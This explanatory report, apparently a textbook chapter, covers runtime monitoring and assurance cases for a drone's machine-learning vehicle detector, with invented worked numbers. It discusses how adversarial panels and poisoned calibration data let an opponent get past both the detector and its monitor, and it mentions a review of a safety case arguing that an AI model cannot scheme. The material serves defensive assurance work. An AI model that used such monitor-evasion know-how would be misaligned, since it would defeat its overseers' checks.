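In these invented results for 2,000 images, the monitor misses 60 of the detector's 100 errors, although it raises false alarms on only 1% of the images that the detector got right. To claim with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 10% of errors, the team could accept no more than 4 misses among the 100. The team needs about 2,000 images to collect 100 errors from a detector that is wrong on 5% of them.

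The team should make a separate count for each important condition, since the dependence may be weak in clear weather and strong over snow. It also needs a count for attacks. In the flood test's invented results for quiet days, the detector left 42 of 100 treated vehicles unmarked, and the monitor raised no alarm on 12 of those 42, or 29%. The team could not have predicted that figure from errors in natural conditions, because the opponent had designed his panel to get past both programs.

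A monitor can be less likely to share errors with the program it checks if the two use different information. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes a drone monitor that reads only high-level control signals and uses nothing from inside the program that avoids obstacles. In simulated flights, the uncertainty measured from these signals correlated only moderately with safety, so separate information does not guarantee that a monitor is good at finding errors. The two programs may also share a camera, a clock or a power supply, and a failure in any of these can disable both.

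### Handing control to a simple controller

When a monitor raises an alarm in flight, something else has to control the drone. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally operates the system and a simple, verified one takes over when necessary. The complex controller can be an unverified neural network. The safety argument then depends on the simple controller, the switch and the measurements that the switch uses. If the network makes a mistake, the system may perform worse, but it stays safe.

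The switch has to act while the simple controller can still recover. Let R be the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. The complex controller may continue only if the system will still be in R when the simple controller takes over, whatever the complex controller does in the meantime.

For example, the drone team could use a learned controller to plan efficient routes and a simple one to turn the drone back at the edge of the province. Suppose the drone flies at v = 13 m/s and needs r = 40 m to turn. The switch checks the position every second, a takeover lasts another second, and the position may be wrong by e = 10 m. With T as the time between checks and L as the takeover time, the switch has to act when the measured distance to the edge is at most

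v(T + L) + r + e = 26 + 40 + 10 = 76 m.

A switch set at 50 m, which is enough for the turn and the position error, would act too late. The learned controller should regain control only at a greater distance, such as 150 m, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating.

These numbers are based on a position error of at most 10 m. By the earlier calculation, an opponent who sends false satellite signals could shift the measured position by 181 m in an hour without triggering an alarm. Adding the normal error of 10 m makes e 191 m, so the switch has to act at 257 m. A longer attack requires a still larger margin, so the drone also needs an independent position check.

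To set the switch to a fallback, the team needs to know how often the monitor's warning time is shorter than the takeover time, which an average doesn't show. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* reports that the drone monitor that reads control signals gave its first warning on average 46 seconds before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. The average would be the same if half the warnings came 90 seconds ahead and half only 2 seconds ahead, but a takeover that needs three seconds would then fail half the time.

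### When no simple behaviour is safe

The architecture works at the edge of the province because turning back is simple and safe, but the vehicle detector has no such alternative. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that deep networks have no straightforward substitute in complex tasks such as computer vision. A second neural network could take over, but it would need the same assurance as the first and might share its errors.

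The drone team can send a doubtful image to its reviewers if they have time to check it. Otherwise, it can mark the area as "not assessed" on the map so that a search party does not assume the area is free of vehicles. The party still will not know whether a vehicle is there.

Control systems can run out of safe options too. A drone that loses track of its position over hostile territory may not find its way back. If it circles, it drains its battery, and if it lands, the opponent may capture it. The team can plan missions so that a safe option always remains, for instance by keeping enough charge to reach a landing site that the drone can find by landmarks. If no such plan is possible, the learned component itself must be reliable enough, and the simplex architecture cannot replace evidence of that reliability. Even a safe fallback has drawbacks if an opponent can trigger it.

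### Drift, fault or attack

An alarm does not reveal its own cause. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and unexpected fog as causes of the same kind of distribution shift, and Naveed and colleagues count noise, drift and malicious inputs all as out-of-distribution data. But each cause calls for a different response:

| Cause | Typical pattern | Response | If the cause is really something else |
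|---|---|---|---|
| Natural drift | Many drones over a wide area | Label new images and rebuild the baseline | An opponent's objects may enter the baseline |
| Fault | One drone, wherever it flies | Ground the drone and repair it | An opponent has removed a working drone |
| Attack | Several drones, at a few places or times | Stop automatic learning, keep the evidence and send a patrol | The monitor stays outdated while the season changes |

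The patterns are only tendencies, since fog in one valley also affects several drones in one place. A second drone can narrow down the cause by photographing the same place. If its images look normal, the first drone probably has a fault. If they look just as strange, the cause is more likely the scene or software that both drones use.

The team has to consider how common each cause of a sudden rise in alarms is. Suppose that out of 100 such rises, 80 come from the weather, 18 from faults and 2 from attacks. The latest rise affects three drones, but only along one road. This pattern occurs in 2% of the rises caused by weather, 1% of those caused by faults and 50% of those caused by attacks. Out of 100 rises, the team should therefore expect to see this pattern in 1.6 caused by weather, 0.18 caused by faults and 1 caused by an attack. The probability of an attack is 1/2.78, or 36%, which is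 high enough to stop automatic learning and send a patrol, but too low to accuse anyone. The calculation assumes that attacks keep their usual pattern, but an opponent may deliberately attack on a foggy day.

Estimates of how common attacks are vary with the type of attack. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) found that many attacks designed to hide objects from military systems were infeasible in operations because they required too much knowledge and impractical means. This finding makes a pattern computed to fool the detector a less likely explanation for a missed truck, but it does not make an ordinary camouflage net less likely.

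A wrong diagnosis can have consequences between states that go far beyond one drone. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study by RAND Europe for the British foreign ministry, analysed five scenarios of attacks on AI systems in armed forces and critical infrastructure. It found that states could miscalculate or mistrust each other because a fragile model's ordinary malfunction is hard to distinguish from a deliberate attack. A government might retaliate for a fault, or dismiss an attack as a fault and leave the weakness open. Even when an attack is certain, it may be unclear who carried it out, especially as the technology spreads to non-state groups. The scenarios show how such mistakes could happen but not how often they would. RAND recommends setting up communication channels with adversaries, sharing information with allies, preparing fallback options, and holding reviews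 after significant incidents.

### Records that help afterwards

Such a review depends on what the team saved before anyone suspected a problem. For the drone team, useful records would include:

- the original images, before any processing, with the time, position, drone and camera
- the exact versions of the detector, the monitor, their thresholds and the baseline
- the scores for every image, including those that raised no alarm
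- camera temperature, vibration and focus, and weather data from a separate source
- every switch to a fallback, with the measurement that caused it
- every change to settings or data, with the name of the person who made it.

The investigators can first run the saved images through the saved versions of the programs. For programs that make random choices, the team also has to save the random seed. If the new scores differ from the recorded ones by more than rounding can explain, something went wrong in the software or the computer, or someone altered the records. If the scores match, the cause was probably in the images or in an error that the saved programs already contained. The investigators can compare the images with those from other drones, check the camera's records and inspect the site.

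An intruder who can change a threshold may also be able to delete the record of the change. The team should promptly copy the records to a separate computer that accepts new entries but lets no one alter old ones. At 5 MB each, 10,000 images a day take up 50 GB, or 4.5 TB over 90 days. If a team with less storage keeps only the images that raised alarms, it will have no pictures of the trucks that both the detector and the monitor missed. It should at least keep a random sample of the other images, and delete no images until patrols have reported what they found on the ground.

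## Building the assurance case

The drone team now has accuracy results for each condition, flight tests with panels and nets, a calibrated threshold and records from use. An assurance case connects this evidence to a decision, here whether search parties may rely on the drones' vehicle map.

Test results, certificates, threshold guarantees and records from use each support only part of what the team wants to claim, so the team has to connect them in an argument. Herd and colleagues observe that complete statistical evidence for a whole system is usually neither available nor required, so developers combine figures for some components with reasoning about the rest.

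### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts with a top claim, which the team divides into sub-claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claims and lists its assumptions, which it relies on without proving. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with the evidence at the bottom.

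Suppose one sub-claim is that the detector misses at most 5% of vehicles over snow, and the evidence is a test in which it missed 11 of 385. If someone finds that many labels are wrong, the team has to correct them and recount. If the labels are right but all the images come from two villages, the test gives weak support for a claim about the province, so the team has to fly over more villages. If a patrol finds that the detector missed 40 of 100 snow-covered cars, the claim itself is probably false and the team has to withdraw it.

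### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) sets out its six stages, each with a list of activities and a template argument with blanks for the developers to fill in. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins et al., 2025) goes through the stages with an example component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

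Stage 1, scoping, defines what the car needs from the component. In the example, the component must detect a stop sign in the right place in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 m of it. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. The argument depends on the assumption that these limits make the car safe enough, which the car's own safety case must justify.

Stage 2 translates the limits into requirements for the model. In the example, the main requirement is a mean average precision of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect, across stated ranges of rain, fog, light, obstruction and damage. The developers have to show that this score is sufficient, which is difficult because a detector that found 90% of the signs with no false detections, but never found the other 10%, would score 0.90 and still break the 95% limit. The drone team would make a similar mistake if it chose a detector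 by average precision and treated that score as evidence of its miss rate.

Stage 3 covers the data, which should be relevant to the setting, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. The example's images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not occur on British roads. Completeness is the most demanding requirement. The example calls for images of every workable combination of the listed conditions, of which there are up to 1,728. One image of each would satisfy the requirement but would not be enough to measure accuracy in any of them. Measuring an accuracy of 90% to within 3 percentage points would take 385 images per combination, or up to about 665,000 in total.

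In stage 4, model learning, developers record each design decision and the reason for it, and test candidate models on data they have set aside. In stage 5, verification, independent testers evaluate the model on separate data with an unusually large share of difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog. They can add mathematical proofs where feasible.

Stage 6 covers deployment. The car's small computer has to store the model's parameters with less precision, so the developers repeat the verification tests on that computer. They also plan how to monitor the component, because use can reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing prostate cancer that could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its developers recognised this hazard only after deployment.

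AMLAS has no stage for an opponent. Its robustness requirements cover natural variation, and its advice to collect verification data with an "adversarial mindset" refers to difficult but realistic cases. A team could therefore follow every stage and never test the component against a printed panel. The drone team can address this by adding its adversary model in stage 1 and requirements for resisting the opponent in stage 2.

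Several teams have applied AMLAS. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. Defence companies are also interested. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announces a conference talk on adapting AMLAS to naval cameras and similar sensors. These applications show that teams can carry out the process, but not that the resulting systems fail less often. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how well the method produces a clear safety case.

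### The Defense Department framework

The framework by Kapusta and colleagues applies to a whole system, including the people who operate and maintain it, and has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, define its assurance claims and decide how reviewers will accept or reject the case. In the second, they repeatedly assess the system, fix the problems they find and check the fixes, until the reviewers accept the case. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use and includes monitoring, change control and regular reassessment.

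Setting the acceptance criteria in the first phase makes it harder for a team to relax them after a bad flight test. But the framework lets the developers choose the criteria, the test methods and the division of responsibilities. It defines a system as assured when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and have accepted the case for it. Two military units could therefore declare the same detector assured even if they set different limits on missed vehicles.

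Kapusta and colleagues call for tests against deceptive inputs and poisoned data, and treat an opponent as one of several external causes of risk. They define risk as the combination of a harmful event's severity and probability. Since no record gives a stable probability for an opponent's attacks, the drone team makes a conditional claim about the maximum share of treated vehicles that get through, however many the opponent treats.

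A team can use AMLAS for detailed arguments about the component and the framework to put those arguments into a larger case that also covers the reviewers, the radio link and the security of the team's computers. Kapusta and colleagues leave templates and examples for later work, so a team that used only their framework would have to design its own arguments.

### A small case for the drone team

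The drone team's top claim might be:

> Within the operating conditions and against the stated opponent, search parties can use the vehicle map to decide which roads to check first, without unacceptable risk.

The limited use is important because a missed vehicle causes only a delay if the parties eventually check every road. If they skipped roads that looked empty, a missed vehicle could lead to deaths, and a limit of 5% might be far too high.

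Three branches support the claim. The numbers are invented, and most come from earlier examples:

| Branch | Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar conditions | The detector misses at most 5% of vehicles in each of twelve slices | At most 11 misses among 385 vehicles in each slice, from 15 villages kept out of training, plus a random sample labelled every month | The other villages resemble these 15 |
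| Deceptive inputs | At most 20% of treated vehicles go unidentified that day | On quiet days, 12 of 100 treated vehicles pass with neither a mark nor an alarm | Reviewers group alarms by site, and the opponent uses at most 40 sites a day |
| Anomaly threshold | The monitor raises alarms on at most 1% of normal images and catches at least 80% of each tested kind of anomaly | Threshold at the 995th of 999 normal scores, and all 14 test images of each kind of anomaly caught | New normal images resemble the calibration images, which the opponent has not influenced |

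The 40-site limit is based on the reviewers' spare capacity on an ordinary day, so the team needs separate evidence that the opponent cannot use more sites than that.

The weakest step in the branch on unfamiliar conditions is the inference from 15 villages to the whole province. Even if the detector met the limit in all 15 and the team had chosen them at random, the team could say with 95% confidence only that the detector misses the limit in at most about 18% of villages (0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05). The team can fly over more villages or restrict the map to those it has tested.

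The branch on deceptive inputs is weakest where it relies on the testers' skill, because there may be a better panel than the best one they found. The case also has to mention the earlier flight test, in which 31 of 100 vehicles got through, and explain what has changed since then, such as retraining on images of panels. Without a good explanation, the later result may be due to chance.

The weakest part of the case for the anomaly threshold is the origin of the five highest calibration scores. The team accepts at most two calibration images from each square kilometre, but the opponent could still produce all five scores by placing strange objects in three squares. The team can limit the damage by capping the threshold at a value based on images taken before the opponent could interfere.

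The case can also reveal conflicts between branches. Suppose the test with 100 treated vehicles used the 990th score as the threshold, while the claim about false alarms requires the 995th. Each result is correct for its own threshold, but the two can't be combined. In the test, the monitor caught 30 vehicles that the detector had missed, and 12 got through. If the higher threshold removed two of those 30 alarms, 14 would get through, one more than the test allows. The team therefore has to repeat the test with the final settings.

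Requiring several tests all to pass does not weaken the statistical confidence. If one sub-claim is false, its test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that every test passes is no higher. However, a good system may fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing in each of twelve independent slices, it has only a 28% chance of passing in all of them. The 5% limit accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that an assumption is wrong.

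### What failure-free tests can show

For critical functions, a team may need to show a failure rate far below 5%. Suppose a component fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the team can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest remaining failure rate is

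p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a component fails at most once in 10,000 trials, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the team needs about 47,000 in all. The drones take 30,000 images in three days, but someone has to establish the right answer for each one, and neighbouring images are too similar to count as independent trials. If the team retrains the detector, it has to start counting again.

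Testing alone cannot show that software has a very low failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby restate this older software engineering result in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* for a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Showing that rate would take about a billion hours of testing, or around 115,000 years. Even with 1,000 copies running at once, the test would last more than a century.

Airliners nevertheless have a good safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers do not begin testing in ignorance, because they already have good reason to believe that the system contains few or no critical faults. Suppose they are 95% confident that it has none. Let q be the chance that a system with a fault would pass n trials. After n trials without a failure, the chance of a failure in the next n is

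0.05q(1 − q) / (0.95 + 0.05q),

which is never more than about 1.3%. A frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a very rare one will probably not appear in the next n trials either. If the engineers had instead considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the chance would be about 50%.

This reasoning could apply to a small controller whose code engineers have verified. It does not help with the vehicle detector, because the team already knows that the detector misses some vehicles.

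### When the opponent chooses the trials

The 3/n bound assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the trials. Suppose the detector makes no mistakes on 30,000 random images, but would be deceived by a combination of shadow and road marking that appears in one image out of 100,000. A test of this size has a 74% chance of not including that combination. The bound still holds for natural failures, but it no longer applies once an opponent paints the combination beside every vehicle he wants to hide.

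Testing thousands of randomly chosen attacks would not restore the bound, because the opponent does not choose attacks at random. The drone team needs another kind of evidence, and a certificate is the most direct replacement, but the team can probably obtain one only for panels on trucks.

A bound on the opponent's resources can also support a worst-case calculation. If he supplies at most 1% of the images in a single baseline, he can move its average by only about 0.01 radii, whichever images he chooses. The calculation depends on the bound being correct, so the case has to include evidence for the bound, such as patrol reports on how much of the province he can reach.

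Where neither is available, the team can report the cost of the best attack found. For example, it might report that testers with copies of both programs, €50,000 and three months never got more than 12 of 100 vehicles through. This is weaker evidence, but the team can judge how thorough the search was by hiring a second group of testers. If the second group gets the same result for €5,000, the first group's search was poor, and a third group might find an even cheaper attack.

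### Do assurance cases encourage confirmation bias?

A team that sets out to show its system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and ignore evidence against it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, as probably the most prominent critic of safety cases on these grounds. She also objects that developers often add assurance after the fact. The paper notes that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, had highlighted similar problems.

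Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or impossible to produce a case free of confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. Habli and Hawkins helped design AMLAS, so they are conceding a weakness in an approach they favour.

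One reply is that a good case also investigates why the system may be unsafe. Recording each doubt, known as a defeater, makes this work visible. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each defeater that lists the affected claim, the severity, the reviewers, the event that could trigger the problem, the response and the remaining risk. The drone team could complete one for staged calibration images and list each monthly rebuild as the trigger. It could also ask two people to write a countercase arguing that the top claim is false. They would probably start with the 31 vehicles that both the detector and the monitor missed.

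Published cases often lack such records. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports that a search of two decades of papers often found partial cases that didn't mention defeaters. Companies may keep their doubts in private files, so actual practice may be better than the published cases suggest.

Language models can help suggest doubts about an assurance case, known as defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for two industrial cases, covering a car's cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Human reviewers scored parts of each defeater as absent, generic, or specific and reasonable. The paper describes an attempt to automate this scoring, because a long list of generic doubts could distract reviewers from the serious ones.

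Independent reviewers can challenge assumptions that the developers no longer notice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model is incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Two reviewers examined separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing reasoning and unresolved defeaters.

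Outside review can also be superficial. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) warns that reviewers who have to dig an argument out of hundreds of pages may mainly check its presentation. The drone team may also struggle to find people with the right experience. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), only two mentioned working on a case that combined safety and security, and one of them described a bad experience.

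The evidence on how many flaws reviewers find is limited. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two of its authors independently reviewed three published cases. In a nine-page argument for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, one reviewer found 15 fallacies and the other found 18. Together they found 29 different fallacies, only four of which were on both lists.

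Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring. But all four shared findings were in the category that includes this error. In the other categories, the reviewers found 13 fallacies and had none in common. They may sometimes have classified the same mistake differently, but a single reviewer would have missed many of the flaws.

These flaws were real, so nobody knows how many both reviewers missed. An experiment with planted flaws would give a known total, but such experiments on assurance cases seem to be rare or unpublished. The drone team could run a small one by giving its reviewers a copy of the case with 20 planted flaws, such as a test result from the wrong version of the detector. If the reviewers find 14, they have probably missed real flaws too, and the share may be higher than 6 in 20 because the team can plant only the kinds of mistake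 it already knows about.

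## Getting approval and keeping it after changes

Before search parties can use the vehicle map, someone with authority has to accept the risk that remains after the drone team finishes its assurance case. That decision covers one version of the system, in one place, against one stated opponent. Approval rules generally require good results within the operating conditions, but they differ on whether developers must also show how the system behaves outside those conditions and when someone tries to deceive it.

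### What the rules require

Civil aviation has detailed plans for approving machine-learning components but no finished rules. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) issued guidance in March 2024, proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a draft of new guidance in June 2026, according to *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026). The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to incorporate the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation.

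The matching industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also unfinished. In August 2025 its drafters expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The European working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026.

The military texts are already in force or took effect before 2026. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, is a directive for all defence projects that include AI. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire testing, which includes how well it survives attack. Their main duties, next to the questions that EASA suggests authorities ask,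 are:

| Source | Outside the stated conditions | Against an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | Does the evidence cover "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions"? | How will the operator detect and manage "cyber threats, misuse, incidents and unexpected behaviour"? |
| Ministry of Defence | Developers must demonstrate safe behaviour for "inputs that fall outside of the ODD" (the operating conditions) | Security analyses must consider "an incorrect output due to a misleading input", and poisoned data |
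| Department of Defense | Independent test data must contain "out-of-distribution samples" | Live-fire tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction" |

EASA mainly wants evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain". This suits components such as the helicopter weight estimator, which flags its output as invalid when its inputs fall outside the operating conditions. EASA also lists robustness testing, but its paper does not mention tests with deceptive inputs. EUROCAE's planned separate report on information security is also still a draft. A civil operator of the drone team's system might therefore answer EASA's questions with a good plan for detecting intrusions, without ever testing the system over a printed panel.

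The British directive requires a component to behave safely outside its operating conditions, which it can do without being accurate. The drone team could meet this requirement by showing that an iced lens triggers an alarm and that the map then marks the area as "not assessed". The directive is stricter about civilian products. If the ministry bought a detector designed for counting farm vehicles, it would have to identify how military use differs and test how far performance drops.

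The directive requires developers to analyse threats from opponents, install safeguards and report every remaining known vulnerability to the person who owns the risk. It does not specify how much the testers should know about the defence or how many attacks may succeed, so much depends on who approves the system. Projects with a critical or severe ethical risk go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. Those with a minor or moderate risk stay within the armed service or organisation concerned. The directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", and organisations that cannot yet comply may plan a route to compliance.

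The directive also lets developers argue that an AI component is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. That comparison can mislead in a contested environment. A detector may match human analysts on ordinary images and still miss trucks under a printed pattern that would not fool any analyst.

The US manual has the clearest requirement to test against an opponent. It requires testers to withhold the independent test data from the developers, but lets each programme set its own pass marks. It also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures for it mature, so it would cover the vehicle detector but not a chatbot that summarises the detector's results.

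### Speed and testing in the United States

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. According to a commentary in the defence and security publication War on the Rocks, the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, meaning those set by the department rather than Congress. The board could presumably waive a test that only the manual requires.

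The strategy also requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, within 30 days of release. These models have the shortest deadline, but the test manual excludes most of them because they are generative. According to the commentary, US Central Command has already used one such model, Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven targeting system to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a 2026 campaign.

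There is a good case for faster approval. Kapusta and colleagues blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about testing and assurance, and argue that the department has to field AI faster than it has before. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. If a supplier releases a new version every three months, a version approved after a year is four releases old, and operators may be using a model with weaknesses the supplier has already fixed. The think tank CNAS (2025) adds that when uncrewed systems fail, the risk to human life is different from when crewed ones do, so the department should adapt its safety rules for tests.

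Weapons programmes can get approval faster without testing less. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that they involve testers when planning purchases and test in repeated rounds. The Department of War fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. It has continued to write test rules since the January strategy, including the manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February.

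The opposing argument is that the department has too few people and tools to evaluate what it adopts. War on the Rocks reports that in May 2025 the defence secretary cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Under the manual, programmes on that list must submit their test plans to the office for approval, so the dropped programmes lost an outside check. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 named assurance as one of four pillars but did not make any office responsible for it or provide any money.

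The commentary is an opinion piece, but its criticism is more persuasive because it supports removing the old barriers. It argues that commanders avoid systems they do not trust, so weak evaluation eventually slows adoption too. It also notes that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. This suggests waivers alone did not produce the intended speed, though the department has not explained the delay.

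A common evaluation harness, software that runs the same tests on different models and records the results in the same form, could relieve part of the shortage. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, asked companies to propose one, Michael Peck reported in Military Times. The harness should accept any contractor's model, simulate "operational stress and network degradation", and carry out automated attacks. It should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, because a model that scores well by itself may not help its users.

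Such a harness would make repeated tests much cheaper and the department less dependent on suppliers' own benchmarks. Passing its automated attacks would be weaker evidence that a model can withstand a determined opponent, because suppliers can train their models to resist a fixed collection of attacks. The harness would therefore not replace a skilled red team like the one planned for DARPA's SABER programme. The request also mentions "adversarial prompts", which matter for language models but not for the drone team's printed panels.

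A waiver removes the requirement to produce evidence, but it doesn't make the detector fail less often. If the drone team had to approve a new detector within 30 days in July, it could run the detector on stored images and fly over printed panels. It could not photograph fresh snow, so approving the detector in time would depend on the test images it had saved the previous winter.

### What reopens an approval

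Both military texts require new evidence after certain changes. When developers update a model with new training data, the Ministry of Defence requires tests of existing behaviour as well as new behaviour, because a model can lose abilities it had before. The ministry also requires developers to analyse the differences when they move a model to other hardware or sensor inputs. The Department of Defense requires each programme to write down in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding. Its examples of change include new sensors, new data and a "rapidly changing threat environment". For the drone team, the triggers might be:

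| Change | Evidence that may no longer apply | New work |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | All results that involve the detector | Repeat the accuracy, attack and flood tests |
| New camera | The same results, the monitor's calibration and the stored test images | Collect new images before repeating the tests |
| New province | Results from the old villages, and the adversary model | Choose new test villages and study the new opponent |
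| Changed threshold | Results that depend on which images raise alarms | Recount stored scores and repeat some attacks |
| Newly published attack | The claim about the opponent | Test the attack if the opponent could use it |

Because the stored images came from the old camera, the new detector could pass every stored test and still fail on the new camera's images, which are sharper and have different colours.

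A newly published attack doesn't change the system, so the team won't learn about it by tracking version numbers. Someone has to be responsible for reading new research and incident reports. An attack that needs only a 2 m panel and a few hundred euros falls within the team's claim and could prove it false. The claim excludes attacks that need a laser aimed at the camera, so it may still be true after one is published, but the authority has to decide whether it is still useful.

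Neither military text has a specific rule for anomaly thresholds, but the British directive requires formal control of all data that influence an AI component's output, which clearly includes a baseline. The same control should apply to thresholds, because changing one number can stop the monitor from raising alerts without any change to the code.

The team rebuilds its baseline every month, and a full approval each time would be too slow. The authority can instead approve the rebuilding procedure and let the team release new baselines itself if they stay within set limits. Those limits have to apply to the total change since the last approval, because small monthly changes add up.

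### Controlling the threshold and the baseline

A threshold has a meaning only for a particular baseline. A score of 7 may be exceptional under one baseline and ordinary under the next, so the team should store, release and restore the two together, along with the matching versions of the detector and the monitor. A suitable procedure would be:

1. The team names one owner for the threshold and another for the baseline. Neither can release a change alone, so one mistaken or dishonest person, or one stolen password, is not enough.
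2. Anyone who wants a change writes down the old and new values, the reason, the expected effect on false alarms and misses, and an expiry date if the change is temporary.
3. Before seeing any results, the owners set the limits that the new version has to meet.
4. Testers who did not propose the change replay the frozen test data through the old and new versions. The data include normal images from each condition, known anomalies and vehicles treated with panels and nets.
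5. If the new version passes, the team runs it beside the old one for a few days without acting on its alarms, then releases it.
6. The log records who approved the change, the test results, the exact files and the time of release. The team keeps a copy where the people who make changes cannot edit it.
7. The team restores the last good version if alarms or confirmed misses leave the expected range, and it practises doing so before it has to.

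The frozen data become less reliable if the team uses them to choose among many versions. Suppose the team tries 20 versions that all break a limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The testers should therefore give the developers only limited feedback and keep some images for a final check. Under the US manual, the independent test data are also expected to grow over time.

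The last good baseline may be much older than the previous month's. If the team discovers in June that an opponent has been staging images since February, every baseline since then is suspect, and the team has to go back to January's. A team that saved only the previous month's baseline would have no clean version. January's baseline may also raise many false alarms in June, so the team might have to mark more of the map as "not assessed" until it builds a new one.

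The US manual calls for the ability to return to earlier versions "or safer modes", but neither raising nor lowering a threshold is always safer. The authority should therefore approve both a minimum and a maximum, and the owners should keep the threshold within that range even in an emergency.

### Raising the drone team's threshold

Suppose the review team loses staff and can check only 80 items a day instead of 150. The threshold is the 995th of 999 normal scores, which gives about 50 false alarms and 8 real ones on an ordinary day. If the opponent also sets off alarms at 40 sites, the reviewers face 98 items. The team proposes using the 998th score instead. This would reduce false alarms to an average of about 20 a day, and the total on a day with the opponent's 40 alarms to at most 68 items.

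Raising the threshold can only remove alarms, which determines what the team has to test again:

| Claim | Test again? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 5% of vehicles in each slice | No | The detector does not use the threshold |
| The detector marks at most one false vehicle per ten images | No | The detector does not use the threshold |
| The monitor raises alarms on at most 1% of normal images | No | The monitor can only raise fewer alarms |
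| The monitor catches at least 80% of each tested kind of anomaly | Yes | Some anomalies may score between the two thresholds |
| At most 20% of treated vehicles go unidentified that day | Yes, with redesigned panels | The opponent can adapt to the new threshold |
| The reviewers deal with every alarm on the day it occurs | Yes, with the smaller team | Their capacity has changed |

The team has saved the score of every test image, so it can begin by recounting the alarms. Suppose all 14 images taken through an iced lens still raise alarms, but 2 of the 14 images of unfamiliar terrain do not. The 80% claim for terrain depended on catching all 14, so it no longer has enough support. The team could test 30 new terrain images, and the monitor could miss up to two of them and still support the claim.

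In the earlier test, 12 of 100 treated vehicles got through. The recount shows that 13 would now get through, which is the most the team can accept. But the testers designed those panels to stay below the old threshold. The opponent knows the threshold, and a higher one lets him use a stranger pattern that hides a vehicle better. The testers therefore design new panels and test them in flights over another 100 vehicles. If 19 get through, the team can claim with 95% confidence only that at most about 27% of treated vehicles go unidentified.

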